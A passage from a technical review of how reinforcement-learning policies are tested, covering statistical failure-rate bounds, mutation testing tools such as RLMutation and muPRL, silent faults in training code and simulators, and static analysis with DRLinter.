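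A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate, and not just bound it from above, can use Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that the observed rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that chance at or below δ, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 runs, which take about four days on the same server. The required number of runs does not depend on the number of states.

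Hoeffding's inequality holds for every failure rate, so it requires more test runs than necessary when failures are rare. After 18,445 runs without a failure, it bounds the failure rate at 1%, while the 3/n rule bounds it at 0.016%. Reducing the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points with Hoeffding's inequality takes 1.84 million runs. If the true failure rate is near 1%, a standard binomial approximation gives the same precision with only about 38,000.

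Statistical model checking applies this kind of sampling to formal requirements. To estimate the probability of a crash within 200 steps, for example, a program simulates many runs, checks each one against the requirement and reports the share that crash, with an error bound. It needs to store only the current run, whereas exact model checking has to store every reachable state. However, it gives a statistical guarantee instead of an exact probability, and each run must end or reach a time limit before the program can check it.

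Gros, Hermanns and colleagues applied statistical model checking to neural policies in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). The network's choice of action in each state turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and the program samples runs from that chain. They tested the method on Racetrack, in which a vehicle must reach a goal on a grid without hitting a wall, and its chosen acceleration sometimes fails to take effect. Where the MDP was small enough to solve exactly, they could also compare the network with the best possible policy.

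These bounds apply to deployment only if the tester samples test runs from the same distribution as deployment runs. Suppose a driving policy fails in 1% of runs in the rain and never in dry weather. If 1% of the test runs are rainy, the failure rate in testing is 0.01%. With 15,000 runs, there is a 22% chance of seeing no failures, and the tester would then report an upper bound of 0.02%. If 10% of runs in deployment are rainy, the failure rate there is 0.1%, five times that bound.

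For the same reason, the 3/n formula cannot be applied directly to runs from a fuzzer or an evenly spaced grid. Uesato and colleagues' weights can correct for a search that favours difficult starts, but only if the tester knows how likely each start is in deployment. The tester also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good produces bounds that are too low.

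Testers often don't know how common each condition will be, but they can bound the failure rate in each one separately. If 3,700 rainy runs and 3,700 dry runs all pass, the failure rate is below 0.1% in both kinds of weather with 95% confidence, and therefore for any mixture of the two. This works for a handful of conditions, but splitting each of CARLA's 66 numbers into ten ranges would bring back the 10⁶⁶ cells, and each would need thousands of runs.

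## How does mutation testing judge the tests of a learning agent?

Mutation testing measures fault detection more directly than coverage, which shows only which states the tests have reached. Tests can reach a state and still miss a fault that matters there. In mutation testing, a developer inserts a known fault into the training code, trains a policy with the faulty code, and checks whether the tests can tell that policy from the original. If they can't, they would probably also miss a real fault with a similar effect.

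The result is a grade for the tests, which can be excellent even if the policy crashes in half of its runs, or useless even if the policy is safe.

### From an inserted fault to a killed mutant

A mutation operator is a rule for inserting one kind of fault. Applying it with a particular value, such as a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, produces a mutant. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the original program several times, each time with a different random seed.
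2. Train the mutant equally often with the same seeds, so that each trained mutant has a partner that learned from the same sequence of starting configurations.
3. Run the tests on both members of every pair.
4. Decide for each pair whether the difference in results is too large to be chance. If it is, the tests have killed that trained mutant.
5. Report the share of trained mutants that the tests killed, which is the mutation score.

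In ordinary software, step 4 is easy because one test that passes on the original program and fails on the mutant is enough. *New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity* (2025) lists the version of this rule that the tool DeepMutation uses for neural networks. For learned policies, the rule is far too easy to satisfy, because two trainings of the same fault-free code will usually give policies that disagree on some run.

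A statistical test can replace it. Suppose a test set consists of 50 runs, of which the original fails 2 and the mutant fails 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a split if the fault made no difference. In that case, any 12 of the 100 runs would be equally likely to be the failures, and the chance that exactly k of them belong to the original would be

C(50, k) · C(50, 12 − k) / C(100, 12),

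where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives 0.0120 for two failures, 0.0018 for one and 0.0001 for none, or 0.0139 altogether. An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so p ≈ 0.028. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the tests kill the mutant. With 2 failures against 6, p ≈ 0.27 and the mutant survives. It would even survive 2 against 9, where p ≈ 0.051.

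This criterion is much stricter than the one a tester would use in practice. If the original passes all 50 runs, the mutant has to fail at least 6 of 50 to count as detected, since 5 failures give p ≈ 0.056. A tester who saw a car hit a wall once in 50 runs would investigate, but one failure is not enough here. Tests that expose a general loss of skill therefore tend to score higher than tests that expose a rare failure, unless many of the starts in the tests trigger that failure.

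Adding tests can also make a killed mutant survive. Suppose the tester adds 50 very hard starts to the first example, and each policy fails from 20 of them. The counts become 22 and 30 failures in 100 runs, p rises to about 0.26, and the mutant survives, although the tests that killed it are still in the set. The 2025 paper proposes a statistical criterion meant to prevent this.

### Why one training run is not enough

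Running more tests doesn't remove the randomness of training itself. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues trained 20 fault-free CartPole policies with deep Q-learning in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023). The policies' average reward was 414 out of 500, with a standard deviation of 143, so some must have balanced the pole far better than others. If a tester compared just one original with one mutant, Fisher's test could return a tiny p-value even if the fault had no effect. Using the same random seeds for both helps only a little, because the two trainings diverge as soon as the fault changes a single action or weight.

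Two kinds of mutant don't help a developer choose between test sets, no matter how often the developer trains them. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original, so no test can kill it. Reinforcement learning probably produces many of these because training can compensate for a fault, as it did in most of Gou and Lu's corrupted training runs. A trivial mutant, such as a CartPole policy that has learned nothing, is so bad that any test kills it, which raises every test set's score.

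### The first operators

Yuteng Lu, Weidi Sun and Meng Sun introduced mutation testing for reinforcement learning in two papers, from 2021 and 2022. In the doctoral thesis *Testing-based Machine Learning Systems Safety Strengthening*, Lu (2023) explains the main difficulty. A reinforcement-learning system learns by interacting with an environment, so it has no set of test data as a classifier does. The researchers therefore used specially designed test environments instead.

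Under their criterion, a test environment kills a mutant if the mutant's average reward there is less than 80% of the original agent's. On CartPole, a mutant that scores 390 is killed if the original scores 500 (a ratio of 0.78) but survives if the original scores only 414 (0.94).

Tambon and colleagues raise further objections to the operators in the 2022 paper. Some change the rate of random exploration, a setting that only algorithms such as deep Q-learning have. Others add or remove a neuron in one layer, which will usually crash the program, so nobody needs a test to find the fault. Some, such as shuffling the priorities of stored experiences, don't correspond to any mistake developers are known to make.

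### RLMutation

Tambon and colleagues built their own framework, RLMutation, mostly from published lists of real faults. It has 11 operators on three levels.

| Level | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Environment | Add noise to the reward; return a next state and reward that don't belong together; return a matching pair from an unrelated step; repeat the previous observation |
| Agent | Leave out the discount factor; add up rewards in the wrong order; never update the state; fail to record the end of a run; use a wrong loss function |
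| Policy | Change the network's activation function; change the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the weights |

They trained 20 policies for each mutation on CartPole and Lunar Lander with deep Q-learning, PPO and A2C. They then compared three killing criteria on the standard versions of the two tasks.

The ratio criterion follows Lu's but uses all 20 pairs, counting a mutant as killed if its reward is below 90% of the original's in at least 80% of them. Under the reward test, a mutant is killed if the rewards of the 20 originals and the 20 mutants differ with p < 0.05 and by at least half a standard deviation. The distance test repeatedly draws 10 of the 20 policies from each group and computes the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions of rewards and 1 for two that don't overlap. The mutant is killed if originals differ from mutants clearly more than they differ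 from each other.

| Task and algorithm | Mutations tried | Killed by ratio | Killed by reward test | Killed by distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole, A2C | 12 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| CartPole, deep Q-learning | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Lunar Lander, deep Q-learning | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

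So the same policies in the same environment can give a mutation score of 50% or 83%, depending on the criterion. Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same criterion.

The distance test kills more mutants, which Tambon and colleagues regard as an improvement, but some of the extra kills may be false. All their fault-free PPO and A2C policies scored 500 on CartPole, so the distance between any two groups of them is 0, and one or two slightly weaker mutants may be enough for a kill. The repeated draws also come from the same 20 policies, so they are not independent, and the p-value probably overstates the evidence. To find out how many of the extra kills are real, a tester could apply each criterion to two groups of fault-free policies and count the kills, all of which would be false.

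#### Changing the physics

Many mutants survive in the standard environment, so RLMutation also creates harder environments. It changes the masses of the cart and the pole in CartPole, and gravity and the power of the side engines in Lunar Lander. For each setting, it repeatedly halves the interval between the normal value and an extreme one to find the point where the fault-free policies begin to earn clearly different rewards. Environments near this point are unfamiliar to the policies but not impossible for them.

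The reward test killed six mutations in every environment, including the wrong loss function and the missing state update, so they are trivial. A PPO mutant for Lunar Lander with a different activation function was more useful. It was indistinguishable from the original in the standard environment, but four of the eight test environments killed it, and those four had weaker gravity. A developer who saw this would know to add low-gravity landings to the tests if the policy will ever have to make them.

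#### Combined mutants

Tambon and colleagues also put two faults into one program. This combined mutant is subsuming if fewer environments kill it than kill at least one of the two single mutants. It is strongly subsuming if every environment that kills it also kills both single mutants. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill mutant A, environments 2, 3 and 4 kill mutant B, and only environment 2 kills the combination. Any test set that kills the combination then also kills A and B, so the developer can save computing time by dropping both single mutants.

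The study combined only mutations that some environments killed and others did not. This left 12 combinations under the reward test, 6 of them subsuming, and 23 under the distance test, 16 of them subsuming. Two faults together were therefore often harder to detect than either alone. But only two combinations were strongly subsuming, both on CartPole. CartPole had just four environments, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

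A later framework, *DRLMutation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), instead offers far more single faults. It defines 107 operators, some for the training process and some for the finished network. In five environments, including CARLA, most of the operators could damage a policy's decisions without disturbing normal training, so a developer watching the learning curve would miss these faults.

### muPRL

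The tool muPRL (also written μPRL) comes from the second of the two fault studies described at the start, which Thomas and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in May 2025. It implements eight of their 15 operators, and all eight change training settings such as the discount factor.

*muPRL* reports experiments with four algorithms (deep Q-learning, PPO, SAC and TQC) on four tasks (CartPole, Lunar Lander, parking and the humanoid). SAC and TQC suit tasks with continuous actions. Not every algorithm fits every task, so there were eight pairings. For each pairing, the researchers trained 10 original policies. They then drew five values at random for each applicable operator and trained 10 mutants per value.

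Before scoring any tests, muPRL removes useless mutants by running each pair of original and mutant agents from the starting configurations that the original encountered in training. If fewer than half of the pairs differ significantly, it discards the mutant as "likely equivalent". If the mutant fails from more than 90% of the starts that the original handles, it discards the mutant as trivial. From the remaining mutants, the researchers kept the mutated value closest to the original setting. The first filter can wrongly discard a mutant whose fault shows up only from starts outside the training set, even though a good test set ought to detect that fault.

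#### The formulas

muPRL applies Fisher's test to each pair separately. For one mutant, the killing rate is

KR = (number of killed pairs) / (n − w),

where n is the number of pairs and w is the number in which the original fails more often than the mutant. Those w pairs never count as killed. If the mutant does better in 1 of 10 pairs and the tests kill 6 of the other 9, the killing rate is 6/9 ≈ 0.67. The mutation score is the average killing rate over an operator's mutants, averaged again over all operators.

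Leaving out the w pairs, in which the mutant does better, makes sense when the fault has a strong effect, but it inflates the killing rate when the fault has none. For example, an ineffective fault might leave 10 pairs that differ only through training noise. The mutant is better in five and worse in five, and four of the differences are significant, two in each direction. The formula drops the five pairs in which the mutant is better and counts two kills among the other five, which gives a killing rate of 40%.

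To check whether the mutants can tell good tests from bad, the researchers built a weak and a strong test set and computed

sensitivity = (MS_strong − MS_weak) / MS_strong,

where MS is the mutation score. The result is 0 if the weak tests score as high as the strong ones and 1 if the weak tests kill nothing. If the weak tests score higher, the researchers also record 0.

The weak set contains 50 starts that the original agent handles easily. The researchers ran the agent from 200 random starts and measured how close each run came to failure. In CartPole, a cart at 1.2 has half its permitted distance left and a pole at 9° has a quarter of its permitted angle left, so the margin at that moment is the smaller of the two fractions, 0.25. The researchers kept the starts of the 50 runs with the largest minimum margin. The strong set contains 100 starts, each predicted by a neural network to be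 the most dangerous of 500 random candidates, much as in the method of Uesato and colleagues.

#### The results

| Task and algorithm | Operators scored | Mutation score, weak tests | Mutation score, strong tests | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, deep Q-learning | 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| CartPole, PPO | 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Lunar Lander, deep Q-learning | 5 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
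| Lunar Lander, PPO | 4 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Parking, SAC | 4 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Parking, TQC | 4 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The last column averages the sensitivities of the individual operators, so it can differ slightly from the value calculated from the two scores in its row.

On Lunar Lander and parking, the mutants clearly separate the two test sets, but on CartPole they hardly do. The paper attributes the deep Q-learning result to a weak original policy, which lets even easy tests kill the mutants. The weak tests killed one operator's mutants more often (0.90) than the strong tests did (0.80), and this result counted as 0 in the average.

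The humanoid has the highest sensitivity in the table and some of the lowest scores. Whenever the weak tests kill nothing, the sensitivity is 1, no matter how little the strong tests kill. For one SAC operator, the strong tests scored 0.10, meaning they killed one pair in ten, which ordinary variation between trained policies could easily produce. The 1.00 for SAC is therefore weak evidence that mutation testing works on the humanoid. The row does show that even the strong tests missed 83% of the trained mutants.

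Five of the eight operators represent fault types missing from earlier lists. These five had a higher average sensitivity than the full set in five of the eight pairings and the same average in two. The researchers could not compute their average in the last pairing.

The paper also compares muPRL with RLMutation on CartPole and Lunar Lander. RLMutation's mutants had a sensitivity of at most 0.04. On Lunar Lander with deep Q-learning, the weak tests killed all of its mutants, while the strong tests killed only 82%. This may be because the researchers used RLMutation's own criterion, which compares rewards, and hard starts also reduce the original agents' rewards. RLMutation's set also still contained trivial mutants, which muPRL removes from its own. Some of muPRL's advantage therefore probably comes from its filter and criterion, which a developer could add to RLMutation without changing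 its operators.

### How much of the strong tests' lead is built in?

The researchers trained a separate failure predictor for each mutant and used it to choose the strong tests, so these are starts from which that particular mutant is likely to fail. A tester can do something similar by training a predictor on the log of the policy under test. But many developers want to grade a fixed set of tests that they wrote before they knew what would be wrong, without a predictor to help choose them.

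The strong set is also twice as large, so it would score higher under Fisher's test even if its tests were no better chosen than those in the other set. Suppose the original fails 4% of the tests and the mutant 16%. In 50 runs, that is 2 failures against 8 (p ≈ 0.09), and the mutant survives. In 100 runs, it is 4 against 16 (p ≈ 0.008), and the mutant is killed.

The weak set is also weaker than any a tester would deliberately use, since it consists of the easiest quarter of a random sample. The experiment shows that mutation scores respond to a very large difference in test quality. It doesn't show whether they could also rank two competent fuzzers, which is the choice developers actually face. An experiment with equal numbers of tests, chosen without reference to the mutants, would be better evidence.

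### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Even a fair mutation score matters only if tests that kill mutants also catch real faults. Thomas and colleagues accept this condition in *Would your tests catch a real bug in a reinforcement-learning agent?* (2025), a short summary of their work. The condition is more likely to hold if the mutation operators are derived from real faults, but a realistic kind of mistake can still have unrealistic effects. muPRL draws most of its values from ranges that other developers use for tuning, and a wrong discount factor tends to make a policy somewhat worse in general. A mistake in the simulator might instead leave the policy excellent in all situations but one, and tests that detect the wrong discount factor may miss it.

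There is good evidence for mutation testing in ordinary programs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reviews this evidence, including a study at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs.

Their own study comes closest to a direct check for neural networks, though it covers classifiers, not policies. They collected 86 real faults for which both the faulty and the corrected versions ran. They put artificial faults into the corrected versions, trained each version five times, and recorded how often each test input exposed each fault. An input exposes a fault if the corrected network classifies it correctly and the faulty one does not.

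For each input t, they then computed m(t), the share of trained mutants that t exposes, and f(t), the same share for the real fault.

coupling strength = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

overlap = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

Both sums run over all test inputs. Suppose there are four inputs, with m = 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 and f = 0.6, 0, 1, 1. The coupling strength is 0.6/1.0 = 0.6, so most of what exposes the mutant also exposes the real fault. The overlap is only 0.6/3.0 = 0.2 because the two inputs that always expose the real fault never expose the mutant.

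These made-up values are close to the real ones. For most operators that insert a fault before training, the median coupling strength was between 0.5 and 0.6, and the median overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25. Faults in the training data had weaker links to the mutants than faults in the code did.

Some coupling would arise with almost any damage, because most weakened networks will make errors on a blurred or ambiguous picture. The study contains a rough baseline for this. Some of its operators damage a finished network directly, for example by silencing some of its neurons, without imitating any developer's mistake. The best of these reached a coupling strength of about 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the operators that imitate real mistakes. The gain of roughly 0.1 is modest, though it was statistically significant, and the realistic mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults.

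The "real" faults also call for some caution. Ahmed and colleagues took theirs from public collections, and *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) found that only 47 of 490 bugs from such collections met its conditions for realism. Attempts to reproduce bugs succeeded in 54% of cases.

There appears to be no equivalent study for reinforcement learning, and neither RLMutation nor muPRL includes one. A researcher could do a small one by taking programs whose developers found and corrected a fault, such as the CartPole program that never explored, and training policies before and after the correction. If test sets with higher mutation scores were also better at distinguishing the two groups of policies, that would be the first direct evidence that mutation scores predict how well tests detect real faults. Until someone does this, a low mutation score is more informative than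 a high one, because tests that miss large, deliberate faults are probably poor, but tests that detect them may still miss the faults developers really make.

### The cost in training runs

muPRL's eight pairings required 80 original policies and about 1,700 mutants. RLMutation's single mutations took 1,360 trained mutants and 120 originals, before any combinations. A developer with one task and one algorithm needs fewer. With four operators, five values each and ten trainings per value, the total is 200 mutants and 10 originals. If one training takes six hours, that is 52 days on a single machine, though the trainings can run in parallel. The developer can reuse the trained policies to grade further test sets, but has to start again after a substantial change to the training code.

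Damaging a finished network is much faster because it needs no retraining. For classifiers, Ahmed and colleagues cite two comparisons in which it was about 61 and 150 times faster. If their coupling figures carried over to policies, a developer whose policy takes days to train would lose little by choosing mutants made this way. However, these mutants can't represent faults that training would have compensated for or that only training would have made worse.

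## Which faults in training code and environments go unnoticed?

Mutation testing starts from faults the developer already knows about, but many real faults are what researchers call silent. Training finishes, the reward rises and no error message appears, so the developer has no reason to look for a mistake.

### Corrupting the data on purpose

Silent faults often arise where the environment and the training program exchange data. The two may run in separate processes, on separate machines or in different programming languages. Gou and Lu built such a connection and corrupted the data passing through it to see which checks would detect the errors.

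The researchers used PPO to train policies on four simulated tasks: Pendulum, the running robot HalfCheetah, the one-legged robot Hopper, and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. Each training run had one fault. Some faults replaced an observation, action or reward with zero, the value from the previous step, the value from a parallel copy of the environment, or a rounded value. Others falsely signaled the end of an episode, hid that an episode had reached its time limit, reported a time limit as a failure, or skipped a step.

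The experiment used 21 such faults in each environment except Hopper, which had 23. Each fault affected a single value in the whole training run, 1% of values, or every value. The Pendulum tests also included 0.1% and 10%. Three random seeds for each combination of fault, environment and share of values affected gave 900 faulty training runs.

Gou and Lu then tried two checks based on the learning curve, the graph of average reward during training. One flags a training run if the reward rises by less than a fixed amount (500 on Pendulum). The other flags it if the final reward is more than three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs.

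When up to 10% of values were wrong, the first check caught at most 10% of training runs on any task. The second check caught at most 21% of runs unless every value was wrong. Even with every value wrong, the first check caught only 43% of runs on Pendulum, 35% on HalfCheetah, 48% on Hopper and 33% on Pusher.

Small amounts of corruption are hard to detect because training results also vary between seeds. Changing one value shifted the final reward on Pendulum by a median of 15 points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 11. On HalfCheetah, the figures were 85 and 146. A developer who sees a shift of that size cannot tell whether a corrupted value or a different seed caused it.

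The final score can also be badly misleading. When every reward was set to zero, the logged score on Pendulum was 0, the best possible on that task, while the policies' real scores were between −1,639 and −1,196. The first check caught this fault because the logged reward never rose.

### Comparing records from both sides

Gou and Lu recommend a step ledger. A wrapper around the environment records every action the environment receives and every observation, reward and end signal it returns. A second wrapper records what the training program sends and receives. After training, a program compares the two records step by step. If the environment returned a reward of −3.2 at some step and the training program received 0, the comparison identifies the step, the copy of the environment and the field that changed.

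The ledger caught all 585 faulty training runs on the three tasks where Gou and Lu used it, and it raised no false alarms in 81 training runs without a boundary fault. It must catch every boundary fault, because they define one as a difference between what the two sides sent and received, so the experiment mainly tested whether the method is practical. The ledger added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum and took up 150 MB per training run on Hopper. It also worked between a laptop and a workstation, where it caught all 21 faults at a dose of one value.

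An episode record stores less data, keeping only the length and total reward of each episode at the environment to compare with the training log. The table shows in how many of three Pendulum training runs each check caught the fault when the fault affected every value it could reach.

| Fault | Rise in reward | Comparison with clean training | Episode record | Step ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
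| Reward replaced by zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward from the previous step | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Observation from the previous step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Action limited to half its range | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Time limit reported as a failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First reward of each run missing from the log | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The ledger doesn't detect the last fault because the reward reaches the training program correctly and is lost from the log only afterward. It also doesn't detect any fault inside the environment. If a simulator calculates gravity wrongly, the training program receives the same wrong observation that the simulator sent, so the two records agree.

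### When a silent fault harms the policy

Most of these faults did little damage. Gou and Lu ran each finished policy 50 times in a clean environment. Of the 728 policies whose training runs passed both curve checks, only five scored more than three standard deviations below fault-free policies, and those five may have had unlucky seeds.

In total, 111 policies fell below that line, and 106 of them had already failed a learning-curve check. These checks therefore missed most of the faults but caught nearly all of those that clearly lowered the average score.

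That is more reassuring about average performance than about safety. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50 runs. The three-standard-deviation threshold can also miss large drops when scores vary a lot between seeds. On Hopper, the standard deviation of the logged reward was 259, so if clean scores vary as much, a policy could lose more than 700 points and still count as unharmed.

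CartPole illustrates how training can absorb even a systematic fault. With γ = 0.99, a pole that stays up forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose the environment reports the time limit at step 500 as a fall. The network doesn't know the time, so it cannot tell the last step from the others, and one step in 500 seems to lead to no further reward. If all balanced states have the same value V, then

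V = 1 + 0.99 × (499/500) × V,

which gives V ≈ 83. The estimate is wrong by 17%, but it falls for both actions, so the policy may still choose the right one.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives another example of this mistake, a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a true end, the best policy may cross the line so fast that the car would crash a moment later. If it counts as a time limit, the training program estimates the rewards that would have followed, so the car learns to drive as if the race continued. A developer who mixes up the two signals gets the wrong driving style and sees no error message.

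Whether a fault does harm also depends on which values the training program uses. In 12 Hopper training runs, the fault changed the last observation of an episode that had ended in a fall. The final weights were identical to those from clean training, because Stable-Baselines3 uses that observation only when an episode ends at a time limit. Another training program might also use it after a fall and learn from the wrong value.

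Training with sparse rewards is probably more vulnerable to faults that erase rewards. If a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal, and reaches it once in the first 10,000 steps, a fault that erases that reward leaves the robot with no reward to learn from in those steps.

Even a harmless fault can make the record of an experiment inaccurate. In 888 of the 900 faulty training runs, the final weights differed from those of the clean run with the same seed, so repeating the experiment without the fault would produce a different policy. Faults in rewards or logs also change the reported score. If only one of two competing methods has such a fault, the effect on the score can look like a real difference between the methods.

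### Faults in published libraries

The Gymnasium 1.3 defect mentioned at the start, which leaves first rewards out of the statistics, is a fault of this kind. To save time, developers often train on several copies of an environment at once, and each copy restarts automatically when its run ends. The restart can happen either in the same step as the end of the run or in the next one, as pseudo-rnd-thoughts explains in *The Value of Autoresetting*. Gou and Lu tested the statistics with an artificial task that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 over five steps. With same-step restarts, the first run in each copy had the correct total of 15, but every later run was recorded as four steps with a total of 14. The counter probably skipped the first step after each ending, which is correct only when the restart takes its own step.

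*Deep Dive*, a guide from the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, lists this statistics tool as compatible with same-step restarts, so reading the documentation would not have revealed the fault. The fault doesn't change the policy, but it can change whether the policy passes a test. A CartPole policy with a true mean of 475.5 would have a logged mean of about 474.5 and miss the passing threshold of 475. Version 1.4 corrects the fault.

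Gou and Lu also collected faults that other people had reported in software for training several agents together.

| Software | Fault |
|---|---|
| RLlib | An agent with no last observation received a reward of 0 instead of its real reward |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards that arrived while the opponent was moving disappeared |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | One-dimensional continuous actions became whole numbers |
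| SuperSuit | Data from the restart replaced the final observation |
| A StarCraft wrapper for the algorithm MAPPO | The program trained on filler steps of dead agents as if they were real |

The Tianshou fault could be serious in a two-player game, where a player often loses on the opponent's move. If the penalty for losing disappears, the agent has much less reason to avoid a loss. The step ledger can catch all these kinds of faults if it has wrappers on both sides of the faulty code.

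### Faults inside the environment

Comparing records would not have revealed a fault in HighwayEnv, a library of driving tasks whose roads consist of connected segments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles*, each simulated car looked for other cars only on its own segment, so it could not detect a car directly ahead on the next one. The fault affected intersections, roundabouts, merges and several other layouts.

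The Farama Foundation's *Intersection* has an old warning that other cars sometimes collide and block the road. The developer attributed these collisions to simple traffic rules and considered them acceptable, but a later note traces them to the detection fault. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), version 1.12 corrected the fault on 6 July 2026, but only in new versions of the tasks. The old versions still have it so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. A developer who tests a policy in an old version may therefore blame the policy for a crash that another car caused.

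The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) list similar cases. In Pusher, the block the robot arm pushes was lighter than air, which caused problems once users moved to a newer physics engine. In Lunar Lander, the optional wind was not resampled for each run, so runs with wind were not independent. The formulas for bounding a failure rate assume independent runs.

Developers can run an automatic checker on a new environment. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker* shows what Gymnasium's version tests:

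- Observations lie within the declared range and have the declared type.
- Restarting with the same seed gives the same starting observation.
- After such a restart, the same action gives the same observation and reward.
- Each call returns new data, not an object that a later call will overwrite.

The last test checks for the kind of mistake that corrupted the starting states in MDPFuzz's Coop Navi experiments, though that mistake was in the fuzzer. A similar checker in Stable Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker* takes ten random steps and checks for infinite or undefined numbers.

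These tests are quick and worth running, but none of them checks whether the physics or the reward is right. A version of CartPole with gravity pointing upwards could pass them all. Gymnasium's checker compares only one step after each restart, so it can also miss random behaviour that begins later in a run.

### Five defects in a charging simulator

Checking the reward requires knowledge of the particular task. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited their own simulator, in which agents assign electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects, none of which had stopped the simulation or produced an obviously invalid result.

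| Defect | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Station breakdowns and the agents' random choices used the same random number generator | Breakdowns differed in all 42 pairs of training runs that were meant to match |
| A limit on the reward stayed on in a version meant to run without it | Not measured |
| The reward function rescaled a distance that was already scaled | The penalty for a detour at the end of a trip was at most 1/10,000 of its intended size |
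| A counter of rejected cars went up every second that a car was without a station | A mean of 9,402 rejections for 75 cars in one setting |
| The network received 13 inputs instead of the documented 17 | Networks with 13 and 17 inputs chose different actions in about 16% of 499 states |

A simple plausibility check would have exposed the faulty counter, since 75 cars cannot produce thousands of rejections if each is counted once. Each extra count also affected training by adding another penalty to the stored experience. The scaling defect made the comparison between agents unfair because it affected the two agents with neural networks but not an agent that used a table of values, which kept the full detour penalty.

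A step ledger would probably have missed at least four of the five faults, because both sides would have recorded the same wrong values. Whether it caught the reward limit would depend on where the wrappers were placed.

Moumni and colleagues found no significant effect of the missing inputs on the simulator's main results. Correcting the random number generator also made no significant difference to an earlier comparison of two reward functions. However, each test used only seven pairs of training runs. With seven pairs, the smallest p-value their method can give is 2/2⁷ ≈ 0.016, and their correction for making eight tests raises it to 0.125. No effect, however large, could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, so these results are not evidence that the defects were harmless.

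Their eight-item checklist uses inputs with known answers. For example, a developer can reject one car for several seconds and confirm that the counter rises by one, or give the reward function a known distance and check that the penalty is in the expected range. To check the random numbers, the developer runs two different agents with the same seed and confirms that the same stations break down at the same times.

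When Moumni and colleagues later rebuilt the simulator, they found two more defects using the checklist. One was not silent, because it had caused a crash, but the other had kept the charging stations full throughout 585 recorded runs. The checklist did not cover three further defects, including one that made the program simulate three periods of the day when the settings specified one. All of this evidence comes from one project, and it is unknown how common such defects are elsewhere.

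### Checking the code without running it

Static analysis checks source code for faults, so it can find some mistakes before training starts. In 2021, Nikanjam and colleagues built a static analysis tool, DRLinter, based on their list of 11 fault types.

1. DRLinter reads the program and draws a graph of its main parts, such as starting the environment, taking a step, exploring and updating the network.
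2. It compares the graph with a set of rules, each of which describes a fault as a missing part, a missing connection or a wrong value.
3. It reports every match to the developer.

One rule applies when a program starts the environment but never takes a step in it. Another concerns exploration, which was missing from the CartPole program whose reward got stuck. The whole check takes about 1.7 seconds.

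DRLinter found the faults in all 15 synthetic programs, but the researchers had made these by inserting faults from their own list into variations of one CartPole program. On six real programs from Stack Overflow, it found 75% of the known faults and raised no false alarms. With so few programs, finding one more or one fewer fault would change that percentage considerably. All 21 test programs were faulty, so the experiment is also weak evidence of how often DRLinter would raise a false alarm on correct code.

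The tool handles only deep Q-learning programs written with TensorFlow and OpenAI Gym. Its graph leaves out the neural network's internal structure, so the tool missed an unsuitable activation function in one of the real programs. It also has no rule for wrongly calculated gradients, and it cannot check whether a reward describes the task the developer intended.

Training code can have all the right parts and still calculate the wrong numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists several such bugs, including a future reward estimate matched to the wrong step and a reward adjustment that also rescales safety costs. It recommends testing the environment, the reward, the store of experience and the loss function separately before training. For example, a developer can calculate the discounted total for a three-step run by hand and compare it with the program's answer. With a reward of 1 at each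 step and γ = 0.9, the total from the first step should be 2.71. If the program returns 3.439, it has counted a fourth reward, probably from the next run.

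## What can still fail after a policy has passed?

A policy can pass a check and still fail in use, because every check depends on assumptions. The requirement may omit something that matters, the model of the environment may be wrong, or the verifier may have a bug. The policy may also face situations or opponents that the tests did not include.

### Safe decisions that end in a collision

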